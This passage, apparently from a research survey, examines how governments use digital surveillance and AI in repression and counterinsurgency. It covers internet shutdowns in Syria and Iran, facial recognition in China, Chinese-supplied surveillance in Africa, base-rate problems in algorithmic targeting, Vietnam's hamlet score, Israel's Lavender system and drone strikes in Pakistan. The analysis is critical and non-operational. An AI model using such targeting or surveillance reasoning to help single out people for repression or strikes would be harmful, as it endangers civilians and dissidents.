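The government also had no simple way to intercept much of the country's traffic. According to Freedom House, the war at one point disconnected about two thirds of Syria from Syrian internet providers, and some people relied on microwave links from Turkish cities or shared satellite connections. Spyware and confiscated phones would still have worked on these users, but interception at the state-owned provider would not. In addition, "targeted" means only that the killers chose the victim, and Gohdes's results do not establish how many victims had actually helped the rebels.

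### Violence during blackouts

The Assad government shut down the internet nationwide seven times between 2011 and 2014. In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) examined whether these shutdowns accompanied military operations by comparing the number of documented government killings each day with the dates of the outages. The data ran from March 2011 to September 2013, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group.

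In Syria, state killings were significantly higher during and just before internet outages. The increase was strongest in regions where government and opposition forces fought directly. Gohdes concluded that the government used the outages to gain a tactical advantage when it was under pressure. Syrian rebels used Skype to talk to one another and advise government soldiers on how to defect. They also used their phones' location services to find military targets and calibrate their weapons, so an outage could disrupt both their planning and their shooting.

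Governments might also cut the internet to hide massacres. Gohdes estimated how many killings had gone unrecorded on days with and without internet, and found no systematic difference. The Syrian government either was not trying to hide killings in this way or was failing to do so. Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports that victims were more likely to be civilians during shutdowns and insurgents at other times. The estimate of unrecorded killings is better evidence about concealment than this pattern, which could be taken as a sign of it because a government would most want to hide civilian deaths.

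Because the shutdowns were few and accompanied offensives, it is hard to tell whether killings would have risen just as much with the internet on. Killings rose before the shutdowns, which supports the idea that blackouts were part of planned operations but also means that they did not start the violence. War damage is less likely to explain these outages than those in the regional comparison, since shelling one city seldom disconnects a whole country.

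Iran is a contrasting case. In November 2019 the government shut down the internet for about a week while its forces crushed mass protests. Gohdes concludes in the CPH Tech Policy Brief that the shutdown was meant to hide the violence and to make witnesses censor themselves even after the connection came back. Disrupting rebel attacks was less of a motive because the protesters were unarmed. She also found that nationwide outages were associated with more state repression worldwide.

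*Strategic disruptions* (Miner 2025) counts 1,118 internet shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016. India has imposed the most, usually in one area at a time. Governments often describe shutdowns as neutral responses to security threats, but Miner found that the pattern in India is consistent with strategic targeting of political opponents. The number of shutdowns is therefore a poor measure of how hard a government is fighting an insurgency.

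Blackouts continued in Syria after Assad's fall. STJ's *Syria Sweida Internet Shutdowns and the Weaponization of Communications* (2026) describes repeated blackouts in the southern governorate of Sweida between 12 and 20 July 2025, during bombardment, killings, abductions and mass displacement. STJ, a Syrian human rights organisation, drew on testimony from residents and journalists and did not assert causes it could not substantiate. The timing alone does not show who cut the connection. Syria's connectivity also dropped sharply in December 2024, as rebels advanced on Damascus, and IODA's *Syria faces Internet Outages as Assad regime falls* explains that its researchers usually attribute such drops in wartime to wrecked equipment, power cuts or people fleeing.

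### China's Golden Shield

China's police ministry proposed a nationwide digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield in 1998. By 2005 the ministry had built population databases, internet monitoring tools and terminals that scan identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list, such as a person who keeps petitioning the authorities, books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras, and the police later added facial recognition.

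Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that better digital surveillance should lead dictatorships to make more arrests and spend less on the public. Protests need a few committed opponents and a larger number of moderates. A government that can't tell them apart spends money on schools, clinics and welfare so that the moderates stay at home. If it can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

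Xu tested this by comparing changes over time in Chinese counties with and without the system, a method called difference-in-differences. The method removes fixed differences between the two groups, but assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the system. In 2006 the ministry honoured about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) for excellent work on the first phase. Xu treated these as having the system and the other 280 or so as not yet having it.

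Spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose 11.6% more in the counties with the system. Another version, which allowed for earlier repression having influenced who got the system first, gave 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as the upper and lower bounds. A third method, matching counties by their earlier trends, gave 6.9%. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended. The award may also have gone to prefectures whose police were already better run, although spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006.

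For the second phase, Xu used 660 counties and city districts that received camera systems in 2008, 2010 or 2012, and a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 that draws on the records of human rights organisations. An average county had 0.13 detentions a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. That is only about 60 more known prisoners a year across all the pilot areas, but the list leaves out people whose cases didn't become known abroad. The increase remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, so it doesn't depend on the regions where China faces ethnic separatism.

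Welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county in places with the first-phase system, and agricultural spending by about 10 million yuan less, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Because public services lost more than security gained, Xu argues that officials were not simply moving money from one budget to the other. Counties with the system also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would have had without the cameras, but the number of pupils and welfare centres did not clearly change. Xu also reports lower harvests, including 12% less cotton. The harvest results are weak evidence because harvests depend on many things besides government spending, and counties that received street cameras may also have been growing into cities.

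These results come closest so far to what the model of Berman and colleagues implies, that a government able to watch people directly has less reason to win them over with services. But in the model, the government provides services to get tips about rebels, while in Xu's account it does so to keep moderate citizens from joining protests. Xu's case, China, was also at peace.

By 2017 the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level in other counties. Police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from the surveillance. Xu could not tell which explanation was right, and concludes only that surveillance worked for at least four years.

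### Facial recognition and protest

Xu measured repression, while Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether surveillance software reduces protest. Their paper, *AI-tocracy*, provides the most direct evidence so far on AI as a tool of political control. They collected 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these with nearly three million government purchases and identified contracts with facial-recognition companies. One contract, signed in 2018 with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people.

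Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

The effect of AI on protest is harder to measure because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. People are less likely to protest in a thunderstorm, and the weather on a given day is unrelated to past police purchases.

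1. They used weather records, combined with whether protests were taking place elsewhere in China that day, to predict unrest in each prefecture.
2. They checked how closely actual unrest followed the prediction.
3. They tested whether it followed less closely where the police had already bought more AI.

Where police had more AI, predicted unrest went with a smaller rise in actual unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in predicted unrest went with a rise of 0.92 in actual unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the rise was less than half as large, 0.34 instead of 0.91. Cameras alone made no difference, perhaps because nobody can watch that much footage. AI that schools, hospitals and banks had bought made no difference either,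 which counts against the idea that well-run prefectures simply had both more technology and fewer protests.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This might appeal to governments with small police forces, but the forces that reduced hiring already had officers to send when the software found a match.

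The results concern the size of surges in unrest, not its average level. In ordinary weather, prefectures that had bought more AI and cameras together had somewhat more unrest, probably because police bought these systems where they expected trouble. The main AI estimate is only moderately certain. In its simplest version, it is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

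Beraja and colleagues found that companies whose first contract with Chinese police came after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low baseline, with only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. Still, the purchases Chinese police make to control protests seem to help develop products that other governments then buy.

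### What African governments have bought

Many of those buyers are in Africa. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a survey of Chinese-supplied AI surveillance in eleven countries. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists them as Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Their governments had spent at least $2.1 billion, according to Tech Digest, a Nigerian news site, on "safe city" or "smart city" systems, which link street cameras, facial recognition and number-plate readers to a police control room. Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

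The total for the continent must be higher, because *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, a count by the American think tank CSIS, includes Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa, which the eleven-country survey did not cover. Both counts record purchases, which do not show that the cameras still work or that anyone is watching them.

DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), from a research group that studies digital threats, attributes these purchases to price, availability and the hope that the technology will make up for poor infrastructure and weak public security. Regulation has not kept up. The researchers who surveyed the eleven countries reached a similar conclusion three years later. According to the South China Morning Post, they found that governments often used systems sold for public safety to monitor opposition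 politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, with too little legal oversight to prevent it. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the survey, said in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that governments were using the systems to consolidate state control.

Effects on crime and terrorism are much harder to find. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that the survey's researchers saw no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Nairobi has had a surveillance system since 2014, built with help from the Chinese company Huawei, but several years later the number of crimes there was virtually unchanged, according to Nathaniel Allen and Marian Okpali in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence creeps on to the African battlefield*. This before-and-after comparison of one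 city is weak evidence, because crime might otherwise have risen, but nobody has produced better evidence that the system worked.

### City dissidents and rural rebels

Camera networks are well suited to watching urban opponents. The police already know whom they want to watch, and an opposition leader has a known face, a registered phone, a home address and a public schedule. The officers who would make the arrest work in the same city. Most of the Chinese evidence concerns such opponents, and a fairly weak state can copy that part of the Chinese system by concentrating its police in the capital.

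Rural insurgents are difficult to find with the same tools. They may have no identity card or use someone else's, they can share a phone or avoid phones altogether, and they live where there are no street cameras. Allen and Okpali pointed out in 2022 that fewer than 20% of people used the internet in several of Africa's war zones, including Ethiopia, Somalia and much of the area around Lake Chad. They concluded that AI was unlikely to have much impact where people leave few digital traces and armed groups hold territory that the state cannot easily reach. Internet use has grown since then, but it has tended to do so first in towns.

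Shapiro and Siegel's formula, *p* = *γ* × (*i* + *e*), gives a rough idea of how much more surveillance helps a strong state than a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tips (*i*) are worth 0.2 and that surveillance raises what the government learns by other means (*e*) from 0.1 to 0.4. A strong state, with an ability to act (*γ*) of 0.8, doubles its chance of control (*p*) from 24% to 48%. A weak state with *γ* at 0.2 also doubles its chance, but only from 6% to 12%. If few people in the area are online and surveillance raises *e* only to 0.15, the weak state's chance rises only to 7%.

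The direct evidence on finding rebels in Africa consists of a few cases. In Johannesburg, number-plate readers helped the authorities track organised criminals with suspected links to Islamic State, but Johannesburg is a large city with good roads and many police. The closest rural parallel that Allen and Okpali describe is in Liwonde National Park in Malawi, where rangers use EarthRanger software to find patterns in poaching, such as increases around holidays and government paydays. A motion-activated camera that can distinguish people from animals has contributed to at least one arrest. Armies might adapt such tools to watch paths that rebels use. But poachers don't usually control villages or punish informers, and poaching in Africa rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic despite such technology.

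Syria remains the best evidence that digital surveillance can help a government target people in areas it does not fully control, but it is a poor guide to the Sahel or eastern Congo. Assad's government began the war with a large security service and a single state-owned provider that carried most of the country's traffic, and much of the fighting was in towns where people were already online. A government without these advantages may still benefit from intercepting a few commanders' calls, as American forces did in Iraq, but it would get much less from a city camera network, however advanced the software.

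### When surveillance backfires

Surveillance could also strengthen rebels by pushing peaceful critics towards them. If police arrest everyone who attends an opposition meeting, the remaining critics must choose between silence and violence. Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence pushes people towards rebels when the rebels can protect them. Surveillance that treats a whole ethnic group or region as suspect, or that leads to many mistaken arrests, could have the same effect.

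Cederman et al. (2020) found that state violence against civilians from particular ethnic groups made armed groups linked to the victims more likely to start a rebellion in the following years. The effect was larger for groups that had not rebelled before. Such violence also made ongoing wars more likely to continue, except when they were repeats of earlier ones. This evidence is indirect because the researchers examined collective violence, not surveillance. The findings apply to surveillance only when police use it to single out a group, and nobody has measured how often facial recognition or spyware has led people to take up arms.

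Evidence from Guatemala suggests that the timing of repression matters. Xu cites a study by the political scientist Christopher Sullivan, which found that police could destroy opposition organisations if they knew enough about the organisers to repress them repeatedly while they still worked in secret. Repressing open protests, however, escalated dissent. Good surveillance could therefore prevent rebellion by letting police act early, but a government that buys cameras after protests have begun may be too late. Chinese police also bought cameras after unrest, apparently without making it worse, but protesters in China had no armed group to join.

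Under the formula, surveillance could also make a weak government worse off. If residents resent being watched, or think that police will arrest them whatever they do, they may stop giving tips. Suppose *i* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while *e* rises only from 0.1 to 0.15. With *γ* at 0.2, the government's chance of control falls from 6% to 5%. Surveillance helps the government only if interception brings in more information than it loses in tips, and no study has measured whether it does.

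Surveillance can mislead rulers too. People who know they are being watched hide what they think, and Xu accepts that preventive arrests could make a dictatorship's lack of information worse in the long run. A government can limit this by keeping arrests quiet, but this also makes its mistakes harder to notice. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China encourages people to follow rules in everyday life, but the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of being caught.

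Fewer protests can also deprive the central government of useful information. Some scholars think Beijing tolerates reports of local unrest because they reveal which officials are governing badly, and Beraja and colleagues mention this as one reason censors leave such reports alone. If facial recognition stops the protests without removing the grievances, Beijing loses this warning. This is an inference, and so far the Chinese data show fewer surges in protest and no sign that the government has lost control as a result.

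The Syrian government lost control of the country despite its spyware, informers and command of the national network. Rebels took Aleppo and then Damascus in less than two weeks in late 2024. The government's intelligence services may have failed to see the offensive coming, or the government may have known about it but had no soldiers willing to fight.

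## Picking out suspected insurgents by algorithm

Intercepted messages and street cameras produce records of millions of people, and software can make a first guess about which of them are insurgents. But insurgents are so rare that a program that is right about most people can still produce a list of mostly bystanders. An army that kills people on such a list may also stop receiving the tips that could have corrected it.

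### From records to a strike

Turning records into arrests or strikes takes seven steps.

1. Collection: the government gathers call records, intercepted messages, drone video, identity registers and informers' reports.
2. Features: engineers turn the records into traits that a computer can compare, such as how often someone changes phones or how many known insurgents they have called.
3. Score: a program called a classifier compares each person's features with those of known insurgents and expresses the resemblance as a number.
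4. Threshold: commanders choose the score above which a person goes on a list of suspects. A lower threshold catches more insurgents and more bystanders.
5. Approval: an analyst or officer checks the suspects and rejects some of them.
6. Action: soldiers arrest the suspect or bomb the place where they think the suspect is.
7. Feedback: the army records the result and uses it to adjust the program.

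The score measures how closely a person resembles known insurgents, which can be misleading. A shopkeeper who sells phone credit to fighters may have nearly the same calling pattern as a rebel courier. The score also depends on the examples the program learned from. If the army's list of known insurgents includes clerks who work for a rebel administration, the program will learn to flag clerks.

Mistakes in the feedback used to train a classifier are the hardest to notice. If an army counts every man it kills in a rebel area as a rebel, as German soldiers in Greece tended to do, it will conclude that its classifier is nearly always right and train the next version on data that labels dead bystanders as rebels. Arrests carry less of this risk because the army can discover that a prisoner is innocent and release him.

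### Why most of the people flagged may be bystanders

Suppose a province has 1,000,000 people, of whom 2,000 are insurgents. The base rate, or the share of the population who are insurgents, is 0.2%. A classifier that flags 90% of the insurgents and 5% of everyone else would list 1,800 insurgents and 49,900 other people, so only about 3.5% of the people on the list would be insurgents. It would miss the other 200 insurgents.

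The general formula is an application of Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of evidence:

share of flagged people who are insurgents = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of insurgents that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0499), or about 3.5%.

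Catching more insurgents hardly improves the list. Even if the classifier caught all 2,000, they would make up less than 4% of the people flagged. Reducing false positives or starting with a smaller group of people helps far more, as these invented cases show. The classifier catches 90% of insurgents in each.

| Population searched | Others wrongly flagged | Insurgents flagged | Other people flagged | Insurgents as a share of the list |
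|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people, 2,000 insurgents | 5% | 1,800 | 49,900 | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 people, 2,000 insurgents | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 people, 2,000 insurgents | 0.1% | 1,800 | 998 | 64% |
| 10,000 people, 500 insurgents | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

The classifier in the last row gives better results than the one in the first only because the army already knew, perhaps from a tip, which district to search. Classifiers are therefore most useful to armies that already have good information from people.

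Accuracy alone is not very informative here, because a program that flagged nobody would correctly classify 99.8% of the people in the province.

Human approval can remove many of the false positives, but it takes time. Spending an hour on each of the 51,700 people flagged in the first case would take one analyst about 26 years of full-time work. If analysts cleared nine out of ten bystanders and kept nine out of ten insurgents, the list would then hold 1,620 insurgents and 4,990 bystanders, so about three quarters of the people on it would be bystanders. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same checking would take less than a year and a half, and about 94% of the people left would be insurgents.

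These figures assume that the analysts have information the classifier did not use. An analyst who looks at the same call records will often make the same mistake. Some AI companies' terms of use require a person to approve each strike, but this rule guarantees little unless that person has time and independent evidence.

### The hamlet score in Vietnam

The American military used a computed score to help choose targets in the Vietnam War, half a century before the current wave of AI. The score rated hamlets instead of individuals, but the steps were the same, and enough records survive to measure the results. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reconstructs the algorithm and uses it to estimate how bombing affected the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam.

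The United States and South Vietnam began rating hamlets in 1967, when American advisers gave each one a grade from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. Advisers and South Vietnamese officials visited hamlets, interviewed residents and answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. A computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and worked through each group in three stages.

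1. It assumed that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from very secure (A) to very insecure (E).
2. It used Bayes's rule to update these probabilities with each answer.
3. It gave the classes from five points (A) down to one (E), calculated the average weighted by probability, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.

In an invented example, advisers report armed guerrillas in a hamlet, which the designers expect in 5% of A hamlets, 10% of B, 30% of C, 60% of D and 90% of E. The probability that the hamlet is an E rises from 20% to 46%, and the probability that it is an A falls to under 3%. The average grade, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.87, which rounds to 2, a D. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time, under fixed rules, into one grade for military planners.

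The real probabilities were partly guesswork. The designers sent officers a questionnaire, got widely varying answers, threw out the most extreme ones, and averaged the rest.

Rounding created something close to an experiment. Two hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.51 were almost identical, but the computer rounded the first down to a B and the second up to an A. Nobody in the field saw the unrounded scores. Planners considered the grade, among other things, when they allocated air strikes. In the following quarter, the share of months with bombing or shelling near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cut-off than in those just above it. The average share was 28%. Dell and Querubin found no such gap for a 1969 trial in which the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them. They also found no sign that the grade affected where ground troops went.

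Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, from a typical level of 38%. It raised the chance of an active Viet Cong political organisation by 25 points and of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points. The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points.

The bombing also lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely. Each new score may have measured security accurately, but the system could not show that American bombs had caused the decline. Modern software that ranks places or people by threat could repeat this loop if its designers do not record which changes followed the army's own actions.

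Dell and Querubin's estimate applies only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. The Americans would have bombed an important target whatever its grade if they had detailed intelligence about it. This makes the result more relevant to weak states, which seldom have such intelligence. But the bombing was less accurate than strikes with modern weapons. Half the bombs from the common F-105 aircraft landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from their target, so a strike could easily miss the guerrillas and hit their neighbours. Guided weapons reduce that error, but they do not help if the army has picked the wrong house.

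Bombing does not always have this effect. Dell and Querubin cite a study by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that random Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced later attacks. In Vietnam, military records and opinion surveys were consistent with the hamlet data. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. The Marines placed small units in villages and funded local projects, while the army relied more on firepower. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, although other differences between the two forces may have contributed.

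### What Israel's systems do in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza since October 2023 is the best-known recent case of an army using software to help choose people and buildings to attack. Israel is a strong state with an exceptional amount of intelligence on a small territory, so its experience shows what such systems can do with good data, though the main facts are in dispute.

The two systems that have received most of the attention are Habsora, or "the Gospel", which points analysts to buildings and other objects, and Lavender, which points them to people. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported in December 2023 that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. The army said that AI was selecting many of them in real time, and that this helped it identify fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

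The journalist Yuval Abraham published the most serious allegations in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relying on unnamed sources. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender learned from data on known militants, scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100, and listed as many as 37,000 as suspects, with an accuracy of about 90%. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source described officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) also reported that early in the war the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Abraham told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that another system, "Where's Daddy?", helped the army strike people at home with their families.

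The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Its fullest explanation, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes a process with several human decisions.

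- Habsora, which the army first used in an operation in 2021, combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may have a military use.
- An analyst must examine the basis of the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.
- An operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians for that particular strike.
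- Being in Lavender's database is not enough to make someone a target.

Despite the denials, both accounts describe software that searches large amounts of data and directs analysts towards people or buildings. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. In 2023 the army said that AI was selecting targets, which is hard to reconcile with its later insistence that the tools only make suggestions, unless it used "selecting" loosely to mean suggesting. The two accounts still conflict on whether Lavender scored people, how carefully analysts checked the results, and how many civilian deaths the army accepted.

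RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test these claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. It still concludes that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and it saw no sign that the army corrected the model while using it. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army told the Washington Post the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

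The reported accuracy of 90% is ambiguous. If it means that 90% of the people on the list were militants, then about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Gaza has roughly two million people, so the system would have wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of everyone else. That would make it a good classifier by the standards of the earlier table. Gaza is also an easier case because the base rate is above 1%, going by the army's statement that Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters. If the figure instead means that the system caught 90% of known militants, we can't tell from it how many bystanders were flagged.

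On Abraham's figures, misidentification would account for only a small part of the danger to civilians. In ten strikes on junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean one wrong target, while an allowance of 15 civilians per strike would permit 150 bystander deaths, most of them in strikes on correctly identified men. This supports Muhanad Seloom's argument in *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that permissive rules cause much of the harm and software multiplies it by allowing more strikes.

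Seloom also gives the case for using AI. People get tired, angry and vengeful, and Israel's earlier wars in Gaza killed many civilians before these systems were widely used. Civilians made up about 773 of the roughly 1,400 Palestinians killed in 2008–9 and 1,462 of the 2,251 killed in 2014. More than 67,000 Palestinians had died in the current war by October 2025, but without an agreed count of how many were civilians, nobody can say whether the software raised or lowered the proportion of civilians killed. The total is much larger partly because this war has been far more intense.

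Soldiers' trust in the software can also weaken their checks on it. One told +972, as quoted in the London Review of Books, that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism". Seloom warns that people under pressure tend to trust the machine by default, and that 20-second approvals leave no time to notice its mistakes. If officers expect the system to be right, they will also send back few corrections for it to learn from.

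In 2025, the press reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was also training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Such a model could translate, summarise and search far more speech than human listeners can, and answer an analyst's questions about a particular person. It could also misread slang or a joke, or produce a confident summary that the recordings do not support. It is not publicly known how often the model makes such mistakes or whether it has contributed to any strike, so the reports are better evidence of the army's aims than of its current abilities.

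### What killing the wrong people costs

False positives harm civilians, and they also weaken the military campaign if civilians respond by helping the other side. Condra and Shapiro tested this in Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012). They compared the number of civilians each side killed in 104 districts each week from 2004 to 2009 with the number of insurgent attacks the following week. The death counts came from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that collects media, hospital and morgue reports.

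More violent places have both more attacks and more civilian deaths, so a simple comparison would mislead. Condra and Shapiro instead used the role of chance in civilian deaths, since whether a stray bullet or a blast kills a passer-by depends largely on who happens to be there. Once they accounted for a district's recent history of violence, they could treat a sudden change in civilian deaths as close to random. They also checked that future deaths did not predict current attacks.

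Attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians, although the second effect was weak in some versions of the analysis. The rise lasted between two and five weeks. Shootings and roadside bombings increased, while mortar and rocket fire fell. The opposite pattern appeared around Iraq's new phone towers, and this contrast suggests that civilians were withholding tips.

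The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Condra and Shapiro matched districts with similar recent violence, a typical incident in which the Coalition killed two civilians led to about 0.9 more attacks the next week in an average district. In their main regression, the same incident would lead to only about 0.015 more, roughly one-sixtieth as many. They point out that the two methods use different samples, but a commander could not tell from this which figure to expect.

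*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found something different. Violence rose after civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but there was no similar reaction in Iraq. The Afghan effect took weeks or months to appear, which suggests that angry people were joining the insurgents rather than that villagers were withholding tips. Killing bystanders could therefore harm a government differently from war to war, through either a quick loss of information or a gradual increase in enemies.

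In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) measured tips directly, using declassified weekly counts from 13 Iraqi provinces between June 2007 and July 2008. Each civilian casualty caused by insurgents led to about 0.24 more tips the next week, and each one caused by the Coalition led to about 0.64 fewer. The second finding is less secure because it was statistically significant only when the analysis gave some provinces more weight than others.

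Civilians have a reason to react more strongly to harm by the government than to harm by insurgents. A family can safely punish the government by staying silent, but to punish insurgents it must take the risk of calling in a tip. In their earlier working paper, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) noted that insurgents could check a phone's call record at a checkpoint, and that anyone they identified as an informer would almost certainly be tortured and killed.

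One tip was about 5% of a province's weekly average, which implies around 20 tips a week, so the effects are larger than they look. If the same relationship held for larger numbers, an army that wrongly killed ten people in a province would receive about six fewer tips the following week. This is an extrapolation, and the Iraqi deaths were mostly accidents during fighting. People may react more strongly when soldiers deliberately kill a neighbour everyone knows is innocent.

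Tips have military value. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) examines 97,006 intelligence reports from Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. Soldiers found and cleared about one more roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs. Reports also increased after insurgent attacks that harmed civilians. Wright and colleagues could not obtain records of harm by government and foreign forces, so the study does not show whether such harm led Afghans to withhold tips.

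Another problem for classifiers that learn from tips is that many tips are worthless. The Iraqi tip lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, and according to American documents cited in the 2016 paper, three in four were harassment or death threats. People screened these calls, and software would need reliable examples of true and false tips to do the same.

### What a weak state lacks

A weak state can buy a classifier much more easily than the information that makes one useful. The Israeli army, which has watched Gaza closely for decades, lists satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, captured documents and public information among its inputs. A weak state's army fighting in a thinly populated border region may have only a few drones and some call records.

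The most important missing input is a good list of known insurgents to train the classifier on. A government that cannot identify its enemies does not have one. If it has confirmed only a few dozen insurgents, most of them from one valley, the classifier will learn the habits of people in that valley.

The shared phones, borrowed identities and sparse digital traces that hamper surveillance in the countryside also degrade the data a classifier uses. When a whole village shares a phone, for example, the phone's records show the activity of many people rather than one.

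Someone also has to collect facts on the ground. The hamlet score in Vietnam depended on district advisers who could visit and ask questions. They collected no data on hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which made up about 3% of the monthly records. Where rebels hold a third of the countryside, a similar system would have no data on a third of the places it was meant to rate.

These classifiers are also hard to test. To be reasonably sure that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent people, an army would have to run it on about 3,000 people it knows to be innocent and find that it flags none of them. Those people would also have to resemble the population of the war zone. Civil servants in the capital have records that are easy to check, but testing the classifier on them would be a poor way to learn how often it wrongly flags herders near the border.

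A government with twenty trained analysts who speak the local languages cannot properly review thousands of names flagged by an algorithm, and will be tempted to ignore the list or approve it unread. If soldiers can't reach a suspect to make an arrest, an air strike may be the only way to act on the list, so people listed by mistake could be killed.

A classifier with poor inputs is likely to rely on whatever its data contain, such as home region, language, age and sex. In many civil wars these traits mainly reveal a person's ethnic group. Strikes chosen this way would look precise in the army's records, but the people living under them would see attacks on their group. Cederman and colleagues found that such violence makes armed groups linked to the victims more likely to rebel.

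## Armed drones in government hands

An armed drone can circle over a district for most of a day and fire at targets seen through its camera, which makes it attractive to governments whose soldiers cannot get there. The United States used drones this way in Pakistan for more than a decade. Insurgent violence fell where the drones flew, although researchers disagree about whether the strikes also provoked attacks. African governments have since bought similar aircraft but lack intelligence comparable to that of the United States. Their drones have worked against rebels who fight in the open but much less well against those who hide, and the drones have killed many civilians.

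### The American programme in Pakistan

From 2004 the CIA flew armed drones over the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region of about three million people on Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. Pakistan still governed it much as the British had, through local chiefs and with few officials. Al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban, all had bases there. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) counts 11 strikes up to 2007 and 38 in 2008. Strikes peaked at about 120 in 2010. Some targeted a named person. Others, known as signature strikes, targeted unidentified men whose behavior matched what the CIA expected of militants, which is close to what a classifier does.

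The United States had no troops fighting in the region and made no other air strikes there, so researchers do not have to separate the effect of drones from that of American raids. But the CIA increased its strikes after violence had already risen, so a simple comparison would find more attacks where there were more drone strikes, even if the strikes were reducing violence.

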